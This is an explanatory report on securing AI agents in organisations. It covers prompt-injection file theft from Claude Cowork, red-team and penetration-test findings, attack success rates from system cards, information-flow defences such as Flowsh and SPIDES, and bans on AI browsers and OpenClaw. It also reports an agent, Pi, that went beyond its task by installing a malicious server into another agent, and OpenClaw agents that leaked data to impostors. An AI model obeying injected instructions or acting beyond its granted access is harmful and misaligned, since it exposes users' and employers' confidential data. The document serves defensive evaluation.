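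- **Apps.** Harmonic Security warns that Anthropic doesn't list its mobile apps or Chrome extension as covered.
- **Routing.** Traffic that bypasses the proxy doesn't get the ID. Anthropic's *Tenant restrictions*, which documents a similar feature with a different header, tells customers to pair it with controls that force managed devices through the proxy.
- **Cloud sandboxes.** The customer's proxy can't add the ID to requests from code in a cloud session.
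- **Other services.** Each vendor needs its own rule. Cato Networks' *Managing Tenant Restrictions for SaaS Apps (Tenant Restrictions Policy)* gives different headers for ChatGPT and Claude, and a service with no such feature can't be restricted in this way.

The proxy must decrypt traffic before it can add the ID, so tenant restrictions require TLS inspection. The organisation normally installs its own certificate on each managed device, which lets the proxy decrypt a request, examine it and encrypt it again. The proxy can then also pass the contents to DLP software. Identifying the theft would require checking which account received the loan estimate, because Claude had a legitimate reason to send the same document to Anthropic. Inspection also makes the proxy a sensitive system, since it handles passwords and private documents in readable form.

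### Limiting what the agent can send

An organisation can also turn off network access for the code Claude runs. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* recommends this as the starting point for cautious organisations. Claude can still produce spreadsheets and documents with the software already in the sandbox, but it can't install more. The page gives the default for Team plans as no network access in one place and access to package managers only in another, so Team owners should check their current setting.

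This setting blocks uploads from code to outside sites, but it doesn't block the web tools and MCP connections described earlier, so Pluto Security recommends turning off web search. It is also unclear whether the setting would have stopped the January theft, because in Cowork's original design the whole agent ran inside the VM, so the VM needed access to Anthropic's API even if it could reach nothing else.

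Connecting a folder with fewer files reduces the loss when other controls fail. According to Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, attaching a folder to a local session gives the sandbox access to the entire folder. The finance employee from the earlier example should therefore copy the budget workbook into a folder made for the task instead of connecting the whole finance directory. Administrators can enforce this on managed devices by limiting which folders employees may connect. Read-only access prevents changes to files but not theft, and even a task-specific folder exposes the files the task needs.

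Removing untrusted documents addresses the cause more directly. An organisation can stop employees from uploading their own skills and supply a reviewed set, as PromptArmor's *Implement Claude Cowork Securely* (2026) advises for its middle tier of restrictions. Organisations on enterprise plans can also scan skills and plugins for malicious content, though Harmonic Security notes that this scanning is off by default. Neither measure covers the documents, emails and web pages that can carry the same instructions. A finance office can't refuse every invoice or grant form from outside, so it is more practical to keep those documents out of sessions that can also read confidential files.

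### How much users can be expected to notice

When Anthropic launched Cowork, it advised users not to give it access to sensitive files and to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison objected that he did "not think it is fair to tell regular non-programmer users" to watch for such actions. PromptArmor agreed and pointed out that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, where many keep sensitive files.

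The demonstration supports the objection. The upload appeared only as a running command, which the user had to expand to see the request. Even then, they would have needed to recognise that an upload to Anthropic, the maker of the product, was using someone else's key. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* argues that ordinary people can learn to spot phishing but have no way to defend themselves against such attacks. That is too strong, since a user who connects only an unimportant folder has little to lose. But the user has to make that choice before the task starts, and watching the agent work adds little protection.

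More approval prompts would not necessarily help. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, mostly software developers, approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the number of prompts grew. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at the company tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included an instruction to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, neither the user nor the model had an obvious reason to stop. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the attack.

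By May, Anthropic had accepted much of the critics' argument. In its article, it maintains that administrators should set fixed boundaries where users lack the expertise to approve exceptions. On its current safety page, Anthropic still asks users to monitor Claude for suspicious actions and holds them responsible for what Claude does on their behalf. It now tells them to look for unexpected patterns, such as access to files they didn't mention, instead of checking every command. Users can't do this for scheduled tasks, which run in the cloud while they are away, and Anthropic advises against using those tasks with sensitive files.

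## Published security tests of computer-use agents

PromptArmor proved that one attack could work when it stole a file from Cowork. Other researchers have tried many kinds of attack on several agents, or compared the same agent with and without a specific control. Vendors also publish attack success rates for their own models. Few of these tests cover a full desktop. Most cover browsers or coding agents, so their results apply only partly to an agent that operates office software on screen.

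### Weaknesses in working products

In July 2025 Jones and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, sorted the weaknesses of computer-use agents into seven classes:

- Deceptive interfaces. The agent plans from a still picture, so a page can lay a false button over a real one, or change between the screenshot and the click.
- Code execution through ordinary steps. Downloading, saving and opening a file each look harmless, but together they can run an attacker's program.
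- Exposed reasoning. The model's written working can end up in logs or on screen, where it may reveal private details or help an attacker predict the next step.
- Skipped confirmation. Hostile content can make a risky action look routine, so the agent doesn't ask the user.
- Indirect prompt injection, through web pages, downloaded files or anything else the agent reads.
- Unclear identity. Other systems can't tell whether the user or the agent acted.
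- Harmful content and inference. The agent may repeat false information, or fill private data into a form that didn't need it.

The team examined three attacks in detail: a visual overlay that misdirected the agent's clicks, an injection that led to code execution, and a manipulation of the agent's reasoning. Operator and the other agents they tested behaved similarly, so the team blames common design choices. The agents didn't track where each input came from or check that a button's action matched its label.

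An overlay that fooled Operator may fail against a late 2026 model, but the design problem is more likely to persist, because the screen can still change before the agent clicks. Current models can send several actions in one batch, which leaves more time for the screen to change before the last click.

In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) found much the same flaws in commercial products as in open-source projects, even though commercial products go through stricter reviews. Their team at IBM Research carried out two penetration tests (authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses) in 2025 on proprietary agents, neither of which operated a screen.

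One test targeted an assistant that diagnosed and repaired bugs in code stored on GitHub. Anyone who could file a bug report could hide instructions in it, using text that GitHub stores but doesn't display. A developer would read what looked like a harmless report and tag it for the assistant, which then read the hidden text too. The product's makers had regarded the tag as consent to "any and all actions performed by the agent". They had also limited the assistant to a list of approved commands, but some of those commands could start other programs. The testers gained control of the container, the restricted environment in which the assistant ran, and could reach copies of code from other projects from there.

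The assistant also posted detailed feedback when an attack failed, so an attacker could practise on their own project before attacking a more valuable one.

The other product let customers build their own agents and ran their code in a container with no limits on outgoing traffic. Data from earlier sessions remained in storage, where another user might find it. The IBM team criticises the assumption that cloud infrastructure that has safely hosted ordinary applications is ready for agents. A security team makes a similar assumption if it approves an agent for a laptop because the laptop's controls have worked for ordinary programs.

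*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, May 2026) is a case study of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, and three similar systems. Several protections failed against attackers with modest abilities. All four agents put trusted and untrusted text into the same model context. They also enforced file access rules at the same privilege level as the code that processes input, so an attacker who took control of that code would face no stronger barrier. The researchers argue that established operating system techniques could reduce many of these risks, though some of the agents' capabilities remain insecure by design.

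These studies say little about how often an attack would succeed, because the researchers chose the products and went looking for flaws.

### A test of individual controls

In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (July 2026), Gore ran 23 tests on two coding agents before and after adding four kinds of control. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5), and both started in a mode that allowed all actions.

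The tests used known malicious files and canary tokens, which are fake secrets that do no harm if they leak but make a leak easy to recognise. A pass scored one point, a mixed result half a point and a fail nothing. In a typical mixed result, the agent didn't obey a malicious instruction but repeated it on screen, where another program might act on it.

| Control | Number of tests | Claude Code, before and after | Codex, before and after |
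|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for malicious content | 9 | 66.7%, 66.7% | 61.1%, 61.1% |
| Scanner for malicious skills | 6 | 58.3%, 100% | 16.7%, 75.0% |
| Ban on deleting files by command | 2 | 50.0%, 100% | 50.0%, 50.0% |
| Operating system sandbox | 6 | 58.3%, 100% | 50.0%, 83.3% |
| All tests | 23 | 60.9%, 87.0% | 45.7%, 69.6% |

The content filter was the only control that improved neither agent's score, partly because both models already recognised many injections without help. It triggered in one of its nine tests, and it misclassified the skill scanner as an attack, which broke the scanner. The sandbox, which the operating system's kernel enforces, improved both agents' scores.

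These percentages are less precise than they look because they come from few tests. The deletion ban had only two, so a single test can change its score by 50 percentage points. Gore designed the tests to check whether each control works at all, so a score of 100% means that the control passed some basic checks, with no skilled attacker trying to get around it.

Gore also asked a third agent, Pi, to install a malicious MCP server. Pi doesn't support MCP servers, but it searched the computer, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there, which Gore hadn't planned. A sandbox that kept Pi within its own folders could have prevented this. When an organisation has several agents on the same laptop, each agent's settings belong on the list of files the others can't change.

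### Attack success rates in current models

AI companies publish a system card describing the abilities and risks of each major model. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, which were unusually detailed because Anthropic had separated the results by the type of system the model was operating. The Decoder reported later figures from the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

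| Model | Setting | Size of test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Restricted coding environment | 200 attempts | 0%, without safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 attempt | 17.8%, without safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Opus 4.8 | General test by Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 5.5% |
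| Opus 5 (July 2026) | General test by Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% |

Gray Swan is an outside security firm, so its benchmark is a useful check on Anthropic's own tests. But the benchmark covers prompt injection in general, and the 129 scenarios concern browsers. Only the February figures in the table are specifically for a graphical interface, and they describe a model that Anthropic has replaced several times. Because the tests are different, the table does not show a fall from 78.6% to zero.

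The July figures are also no longer the latest. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and their system card has a separate section on prompt injection in agents (see the contents list in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). An organisation whose agent uses one of these models should first check that section for any results on screen operation.

A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 95% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts and would almost certainly succeed within 200. The lower measured figure suggests that attacks succeed easily in some situations and almost never in others. An attacker who can send many emails or plant text on many pages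 gets many attempts, so the single-attempt figure understates the risk.

Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers use whatever works best rather than choosing at random.

Tests also differ in whether the attacker adapts. Some replay a fixed set of attacks, while in others the attacker sees how the model responds and tries again with a better attack. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of browser agents, cites earlier research in which adaptive attacks repeatedly defeated trained models and filters. A low attack success rate on a fixed set is therefore weak evidence that an agent can resist a determined attacker.

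The safeguards also reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts by about 21 percentage points in the February test. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's description of Opus 5 as nearly immune applies to the company's own software. A firm that connects the same model to its own client should check which safeguards it still has.

"Safety" in a system card can refer to different things. Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 reports how often the model refused malicious requests for coding and computer use. This measures resistance to malicious users, and a model could do well on it but still obey a hidden instruction while working for an honest employee.

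### Whether prompt injection can be fixed

The optimistic case is that newer models are getting better at resisting prompt injection. Opus 5 let through fewer than half as many attacks as Opus 4.8 in the Gray Swan test. Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5, from June 2026, resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. After the July results, The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved the problem for browsers. If training keeps reducing the rate of successful attacks, prompt injection could become like spam, which filters reduce to a tolerable level.

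The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data. A database program can receive a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so it never runs the name as a command, but a language model has no such channels. Pirch and colleagues similarly argue that later text can override the security rules written into an agent's instructions, because only the model applies those rules. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

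Progress has also been uneven. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that the card reported this with little emphasis beneath a reassuring headline. It also noted comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Yet Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. These findings can both be true because a model can improve on one test and get worse on another, so a buyer can't assume that each new model is safer than the last.

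Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a fix. Someone who wants fewer incidents can fairly point to the falling rates. But a security engineer usually wants a flaw closed, so that the attack fails no matter how often the attacker tries. The sceptics have the stronger case on this narrower question, because none of the published rates for trained models meets that standard.

The rate still matters, but how much depends on what the agent can reach. A spam filter that misses 2% of messages is useful because one more advertisement does little harm, but in the finance office, one successful injection could make the agent send out the salary sheet. An organisation could reasonably accept a 2% rate for an agent that reads public web pages in an empty browser and reject it for one that works in the payroll system.

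### Information-flow control

Information-flow control can limit the damage from an attack without relying on the model to recognise it. The idea dates from the 1970s. Software attaches labels to data, carries them along as the data moves, and checks them before anything leaves the system or changes an important file.

Two kinds of label matter here. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, depending on its source. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When a program combines data from several sources, the result takes the strictest labels. If any input is untrusted, so is the result, and only people who may read every input may read the result. For example, if the finance office and the funder may read the budget, while the finance and personnel offices may read the salary sheet, a file made from both is for the finance office alone:

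{finance, funder} ∩ {finance, personnel} = {finance}

Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, published in November, applied this to the shell, the program through which an agent runs typed commands. The effects of a command are hard to predict from its text, so Flowsh watches what the command does:

1. It runs the command in a sandbox, whose only ways out are files and network connections that Flowsh monitors.
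2. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records every file the command opens, and a proxy records every site it contacts. Flowsh adds the labels of these inputs to a running label for the command.
3. Before a network request leaves, the proxy compares the running label with the destination. It holds back a request that breaks the rules, because nobody can recall data after it has gone.
4. Flowsh keeps changes to files in a temporary layer. When the command ends, it applies them if the rules allow, or asks the user to approve or reject them together.
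5. It saves the labels with the files, so they still apply in later sessions.

Under the tested rules, a network request may go ahead if all the inputs so far are trusted or if the recipient may read the data. Suppose the finance employee's agent reads the budget and then a web page with a hidden instruction to send the budget to a stranger. The page makes the running label untrusted, and the stranger isn't on the budget's list of readers, so the proxy stops the request even if the model tries to follow the instruction.

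The researchers tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and software tasks and 19 attacks, running each three times. They assumed that once hostile text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything it produced. They compared Flowsh with three ordinary sandboxes and with a simpler form of information-flow control that treats all shell output as untrusted and private.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, no approvals available | Tasks completed, no approvals available | Tasks completed, with approvals | Approval requests per completed task |
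|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 100% | 94.1% | 96.1% | 6.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 7.7% | 76.5% | 76.5% | 5.7 |
| Strict sandbox | 0% | 47.1% | 47.1% | 0 |
| Simple flow control | 0% | 35.3% | 60.8% | 1.8 |
| Flowsh | 0% | 58.8% | 88.2% | 1.2 |

The 100% rate for the lax sandbox follows from the assumption that the model always obeys the attacker, so it isn't comparable with the rates in system cards. The 0% rate for Flowsh is more informative because it held even under that assumption.

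Flowsh's restrictions also left some work unfinished. With nobody available to approve exceptions, it completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. Tasks also took 17% to 34% longer than with the lax sandbox, a range that includes a second set of 89 programming and system tasks.

With approvals, Flowsh did nearly as well as the lax sandbox and asked for approval far less often. In 39 of 45 attacks, its first request concerned the attack, so a user would not have clicked through harmless prompts first. However, the test used an ideal approver who always rejected the attack. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown whether real people would decide better with the information Flowsh provides.

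The protection also depends on correct labels. Flowsh gives a single label to everything from one site, although a site such as GitHub hosts material from millions of people. Because the tested rules let trusted inputs lead to any destination, they don't stop a model from sending a private file to the wrong place by mistake. An organisation can remove that exception, but doing so produces more approval requests.

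### Why a screen is harder than a shell

The operating system can observe which files a shell command opens and which sites it connects to. But a screenshot is a single image that may show the employee's own notes next to a stranger's email, with nothing in the pixels to indicate who wrote what. If the software labels the whole image by its least trusted part, almost every screenshot becomes untrusted, and the agent needs approval for almost every important action.

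The effects of a click are also harder to determine. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that a click conveys little meaning by itself but can confirm a destructive operation. The same click command can open a menu or delete an account, depending on the button and the code behind it. Flowsh can hold a changed file in a temporary layer until somebody approves it, but a click in a web application usually takes effect on another company's server, where the customer has no such layer.

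Zverev and colleagues came closest to a solution for browsers with SPIDES, a system that gives the model a text description of the page's elements instead of a screenshot. Website operators add labels to their pages' code. A shop, for example, could mark a customer's review as untrusted and a saved card number as private. SPIDES replaces both with placeholders. The agent can have a separate model, which has no tools, process the hidden text, or it can reveal the text, which tightens the limits on what it can do next. SPIDES requires trusted inputs for clicks and submissions that could act under the user's account, and it lets data go only to sites that are allowed to read it. The user decides on exceptions.

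The researchers built 28 linked websites for the test, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. Under the same worst-case assumption about the model, SPIDES blocked every attack with each of five models and completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks. An earlier defence, which asks for approval when data passes from one site to another, failed to stop 53.2% to 73.2% of attacks. It misses leaks within a single site, such as when the agent posts private account details in a public comment.

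SPIDES works well on the test sites because they have the labels. On the open web, many site operators would have to add them, and users would have to decide which operators to trust. SPIDES doesn't work with screenshots, and a desktop program would need an equivalent of the labelled page. For an agent that operates the finance employee's records program from screenshots, information-flow control remains a research problem. A reviewer has to rely on cruder controls, such as limiting which programs are open and which accounts are signed in.

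### Applying the results to another product

Of the findings in these tests, the classes of weakness are the most likely to apply to other agents. They appeared in commercial and open-source agents from different makers, using different models, and follow from features that most agents share. A reviewer can turn each class into a question for any vendor, such as whether the agent checks the screen again just before an important click.

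An attack success rate applies only to the model, setting and safeguards tested. Opus 4.6, for example, resisted every attack in a coding environment but often failed to do so on a graphical interface. Vendors can also replace the model in a product without changing the product's name, so the reviewer should ask which model the agent uses and whether the vendor will announce a change.

Test results for a control are useful if the agent's actions pass through it. Gore's sandbox worked as well on a modified version of Pi as on Claude Code. But its network filter conflicted with a proxy built into Codex, and Gore couldn't get the two to work together. Installing a control on another agent, or on a later version of the same agent, requires a new test.

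A sandbox result from a coding agent says even less about screen operation, because the agent's clicks can act on applications outside the sandbox.

The flaws that IBM's testers found in specific products are a poor guide to other products, and the vendors may have fixed them since. Reviewers can learn more from the excuses behind those flaws. If a vendor says that the user's approval of each task or a list of permitted commands protects the agent from prompt injection, the reviewer should ask for a demonstration with hostile content. A vendor that claims to use information-flow control should be able to explain who assigns the labels and which of the agent's files, connections and clicks the software checks.

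## Decisions to block AI browsers and OpenClaw

Some organisations have banned agents instead of trying to control them. On 1 December 2025 Gartner, a business and technology research firm, advised security chiefs to block all AI browsers. In the first half of 2026, universities and companies banned OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs continuously on the user's own machine. In both cases the main worry was that the agent works with whatever access its user has. Such bans are hard to enforce beyond the devices an organisation manages. By mid-2026 Gartner was also teaching clients how to use OpenClaw safely, and Microsoft had helped produce a contained version for Windows.

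### Gartner's advice on AI browsers

Gartner's note *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now* defines an AI browser by two features, according to Decision Marketing's *Gartner urges brands to block agentic AI browsers ‘now’*. The first is a sidebar that summarises, searches or translates web content using AI services from the browser's developer. The second is the ability to navigate websites and complete tasks by itself, "especially within authenticated web sessions", meaning sites where the user has signed in. The note's three analysts gave Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas as examples.

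The sidebar risks data loss because it often sends the current page, browsing history and open tabs to the developer's cloud service. The analysts called such a loss "irreversible and untraceable", according to Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban*, an opinion piece that opposes the advice.

Most of the other risks come from the browser's ability to act. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists them:

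- Hidden instructions on a web page could turn the agent against its user.
- Faulty reasoning could lead it to make an expensive mistake, such as booking the wrong flight.
- A phishing site could trick it into giving away login details.
- Employees could tell it to complete their mandatory cybersecurity training.

The last risk sounds minor, but the training system would then hold a false record of who had taken the course.

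TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now* reported Gartner's conclusion that chief information security officers "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future". The analysts objected that the default settings put user experience ahead of security. They also expected understanding the risks to take "years, not months", according to Thurrott's *Gartner*.

The advice allows an organisation to make an exception for a particular browser if it has assessed the AI services behind it and found their security acceptable. The organisation should then warn employees that anything they view could go to those services, and that they should keep highly sensitive data out of the tab while they use the sidebar. Information Security Buzz adds that Gartner wants extensive risk analysis, strict policies, continuous monitoring and a very limited list of permitted applications.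 Organisations with a low tolerance for risk may need to keep their block for longer, because Gartner doubts that anyone can eliminate all the risks.

Some suppliers doubt that customers can carry out the assessment. Will Tran of the security company Spin.AI told TechNewsWorld that vendors won't let customers audit a model's workings or its training data. Akhil Verghese of Krazimo, an AI consultancy, said the terms of service may change after approval. Tran is right about the model, but an ordinary software review can still establish what the vendor stores and for how long.

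A bigger weakness is that the assessment mainly addresses the sidebar. A vendor could protect every page it receives and still supply an agent that submits the wrong form. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, which sells browser security, recommends controls that address this problem more directly, including limits on the sites the browser can reach, strict DLP rules and scans of everything it downloads.

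### How an agent inherits the user's sessions

When an employee signs in to a website, the site checks the password and any second factor, then gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data containing an identifier that is very hard to guess. The browser attaches the cookie to each later request to that site, so the employee doesn't have to enter the password on every page. Until the session expires or the employee signs out, the site treats any request with a valid cookie as the employee's own.

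An agent built into the browser uses the same cookies. Suppose the finance employee from the earlier examples has signed in to the grant funder's site in an AI browser. When the agent opens the form, the browser attaches the cookie and the funder's server returns the employee's saved draft. The browser attaches the cookie again when the agent submits the form, so the funder's records list the employee as the sender. The agent never needs the password or the code from the employee's phone. If a hidden instruction then sends the agent to the payroll system while the employee is signed in there, the payroll server will accept its requests too.

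The agent also weakens a protection that ordinary browsers provide. A script on one website normally can't read a page from another, even if both are open in the same browser. Alex Lisle of Reality Defender, which makes deepfake detection tools, told TechNewsWorld that an AI browser understands all the open tabs and the data in them. It can carry information between sites as a person does with copy and paste. A hostile page can therefore try to use the agent to get data that its own code couldn't reach.

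The cookie doesn't show whether the person or the agent made a request, but a site may find other clues. In *Should Organizations Block AI Browsers?* (Alger, 2025), Randolph Barr of Cequence Security warns that AI browsers have recognisable extensions, network patterns and ways of acting on a page. An attacker could detect them with a few lines of JavaScript and then target their users. An honest site could look for the same signs, but recognising an AI browser doesn't establish who clicked a particular button.

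Sites could detect agents more reliably if agents identified themselves, but some don't. Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse for not identifying itself, according to ClawBeat's *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), an October summary of an article in The Hacker News.

An organisation can reduce the problem by giving the agent a separate browser profile with no saved logins, so that it has only the sessions someone opens for it. Websites can help by asking for a fresh login before a payment or a change of bank details, but the agent's user can't make them do this.

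### OpenClaw and the organisations that banned it

OpenClaw, previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, is free and open source and went viral in January 2026. Users send it instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, according to Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026), and it can run shell commands, manage files and use other online services. Its central program, the gateway, can start automatically and keep running in the background. On a Mac, an optional companion app gives the gateway access to the camera and to screen recording. The gateway can run on a different computer, so the screen's contents can leave the Mac without going through a web browser.

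Colorado State University banned OpenClaw from all devices it owns or manages. According to Claw Times, the university's IT division cited "significant cybersecurity and data-privacy risks" and warned that the agent can change files, send emails and run system commands "even when a user is not actively at the computer". The university also told people not to use OpenClaw to process or store university information.

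Colorado State required anyone who had already installed OpenClaw on a managed device, or connected it to a university account, to revoke its access to services such as Microsoft 365 and OneDrive. The university recommended uninstalling it and checking sent emails, cloud storage and calendar entries for unexpected actions. Researchers can request an exception by describing their purpose, the sensitivity of the data, their safeguards and how long they need the software.

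The University of Helsinki (2026) prohibited OpenClaw on its centrally managed devices from 7 May 2026, citing ethical, information security and data protection reasons. The university objects to how OpenClaw operates and to its extensive access rights, especially where it could handle personal data or non-public university information, and concludes that the risk is greater than it will accept. The university had already found OpenClaw installed on some of its devices. Nobody had reported any damage, but interest in the software was growing.

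Helsinki's ban also covers similar personal agents, such as IronClaw, ZeroClaw and Nanobot, because an open-source project can change its name or reappear in a new version. The university may permit OpenClaw for AI research if the environment is isolated, the agent has its own accounts with limited rights, and all the data is public or synthetic.

Other universities restricted OpenClaw to different degrees. SMU's *OIT Quarterly Security Update* (2026) announced in April that the software was "not approved" for university devices because of security concerns. According to AcademicJobs' *Multiple Chinese Universities Issue Urgent Bans on OpenClaw AI Agent*, more than a dozen Chinese universities issued notices about OpenClaw between 9 and 12 March. Zhuhai College of Science and Technology banned it across campus and scanned for violations, while Jiangsu Normal University told users to run it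 in isolated virtual machines or in the cloud.

The South Korean firms Naver, Kakao and Karrot Market banned OpenClaw from their corporate networks because they considered its risks "difficult for the company to manage or control", according to Adversa AI, an AI security vendor. Adversa also reports that Meta followed in mid-February after an internal incident, and that China's industry ministry barred the agent from banks, state-owned enterprises and government agencies. WIRED reported on several corporate bans, including one at Valere, which then tested OpenClaw on an old computer. An old computer is a sensible place for such a test if it holds no client files or saved logins.

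### The case for blocking

Supporters of a ban argue that OpenClaw has too much power and too few limits. Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, told CSO Online (in an article reposted on longform.social) that such tools "can do basically anything that a user can do" while someone outside controls them. He considered the available safeguards new and unproven, noted that researchers had already got around them, and advised security chiefs to ban the software. In a separate advisory on OpenClaw, Gartner called the risks "unacceptable" and the design "insecure by default".

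Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (February 2026) warns that OpenClaw can install skills containing code from strangers and read outside text containing hostile instructions. Both feed into the same agent loop, and the agent keeps its login credentials between tasks. Microsoft therefore advised treating OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and keeping it off standard workstations. It recommended that organisations that had to evaluate OpenClaw use a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer, with accounts made for the purpose and no sensitive data.

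OpenClaw's supporters would reply that its freedom makes it useful. "The only rule is that it has no rules," Ben Seri of the security company Zafran told Fortune (2026). OpenClaw's makers haven't decided in advance what the agent may do, so users can adapt it to almost any task. But this also makes it hard for a security team to predict what the agent will do once approved. The security vendor Zscaler points out that OpenClaw's own FAQ acknowledges that no setup is perfectly secure.

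Some experimental evidence supports these fears. Claw Times describes a study by researchers from Harvard, MIT and Northeastern University in which OpenClaw agents in simulated environments obeyed people pretending to be their owners and leaked sensitive information. One agent disabled a whole email application when asked to delete a single email. That mistake didn't require an attacker, so better protection against prompt injection alone wouldn't have prevented it.

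A ban is also easier to reverse than a data leak. An organisation that blocks an agent for six months loses some convenience and perhaps some productivity, but one that leaks patient records or salary data can't get them back. This argument is strongest for organisations that hold sensitive records and have no isolated machines for testing the software.

### How organisations enforce a ban

Some employees don't read written prohibitions, so organisations also use technical controls. Jamf, which sells management and security software for Apple devices, has published instructions for keeping OpenClaw off Macs. It recommends combining several methods because none is enough on its own.

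| Control on a managed Mac | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network filter | Blocks OpenClaw's own websites, including the usual download page | Installation through npm and other package managers |
| Application control | Stops the companion app from opening | The gateway, which does most of the work |
| Detection rules | Alert the security team to known installation commands, folders and startup entries | Copies with different names |
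| Inventory scripts | Report which devices have OpenClaw and which skills it uses | Devices outside the management system |
| Removal script | Deletes common installations and their working folders | Versions built from source code, and deliberately disguised copies |

Application control works poorly against OpenClaw. Jamf's rule identifies the companion app by its digital signature, which ties a program to its developer, but the gateway has no such signature. Advanced users can also install OpenClaw through npm, which runs on Node. Many developers need Node, a general-purpose program, for other work, so an organisation can't simply ban it.

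The detection rules depend heavily on names. One of them matches twelve ways to type the installation command, including the misspelling "isntall". A user who renames the program or its folder may still escape detection, and a rule for OpenClaw won't necessarily find ZeroClaw. Helsinki's broader wording solves this problem in principle, but the security team still needs a separate way to find each agent.

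Deleting the software doesn't always end its access. When a user connects an agent to Gmail or Microsoft 365, the service issues a token, a code that lets the agent in without the password. Anyone who has copied the token can keep using it after the software is deleted. Jamf therefore tells organisations to consider revoking tokens and sessions after removal, much as Colorado State did.

Microsoft (2026) announced in May that Defender and its MDM system, Intune, could find OpenClaw on Windows and block "common ways" in which it runs. The feature was a preview for organisations in an early-access programme, and at first it covered only OpenClaw. Microsoft's documentation from that month limits detection and blocking to Windows devices enrolled in Intune. Cloud Wars describes a later expansion that lists every device on which a given agent has appeared and extends audits to Claude Code, OpenAI's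 Codex and GitHub's command-line assistant.

These controls only cover devices the organisation manages. An employee can install OpenClaw on a home computer, sign in to a work account and give the agent access to the mailbox. The organisation can make this harder with Conditional Access, Microsoft's rules that grant or refuse sign-in according to the account, the device's state and the assessed risk. If the rules accept only managed devices, the home computer can't open the mailbox. An agent that runs on a vendor's servers is harder to catch, because it may connect through a permission the employee granted online, with nothing installed on a work device. To block it, administrators have to control which outside applications employees can connect to their accounts.

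### The critics' case

The most common objection to a ban is that employees will keep using agents where the organisation can't see them. Barr expects employees to try AI browsers at home first, then bring the habit to work through personal devices or browser synchronisation, which copies settings and data between computers. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, a security training company, told Infosecurity Magazine that "blanket bans are rarely sustainable long-term strategies" and recommended assessing the AI service behind each browser. Gartner's own Max Goss made a similar argument about agents in general in April 2026, warning that employees who can't work with the approved tools will probably turn to "shadow AI", AI tools the organisation hasn't approved, and that these carry far greater risks (Gartner, 2026).

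The available figures show that unapproved use is common, though they come from companies with a commercial interest in the problem. The Biggish's *OpenClaw's security flaws expose enterprise risk* reports that Token Security, a security vendor, found unauthorised OpenClaw deployments at 22% of its enterprise customers. The article's headline wrongly presents this as 22% of all deployments. Token's customers may differ from other companies, and a company is counted even if it has only one installation. Gartner reports that only 13% of organisations think they have the right governance for AI agents, but it sells advice on that subject.

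None of these figures shows that bans cause hidden use. Some employees would install OpenClaw at home whether or not their employer blocked it at work, and Helsinki found copies on its devices when it announced its ban. Testing the critics' claim would require comparing organisations with and without bans, or measuring use on personal devices before and after a ban. Total use also matters, because a ban could reduce it while increasing the share that is hidden.

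The second objection is that a ban on named products misses agents in software the organisation has already approved. Thurrott pointed out in December 2025 that Microsoft Edge, which comes with Windows, already met Gartner's definition of an AI browser, and that Google was adding similar abilities to Chrome. Security Boulevard's opinion piece gives Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and Zoom as further examples, and argues that organisations can ban Comet and Atlas but not Microsoft.

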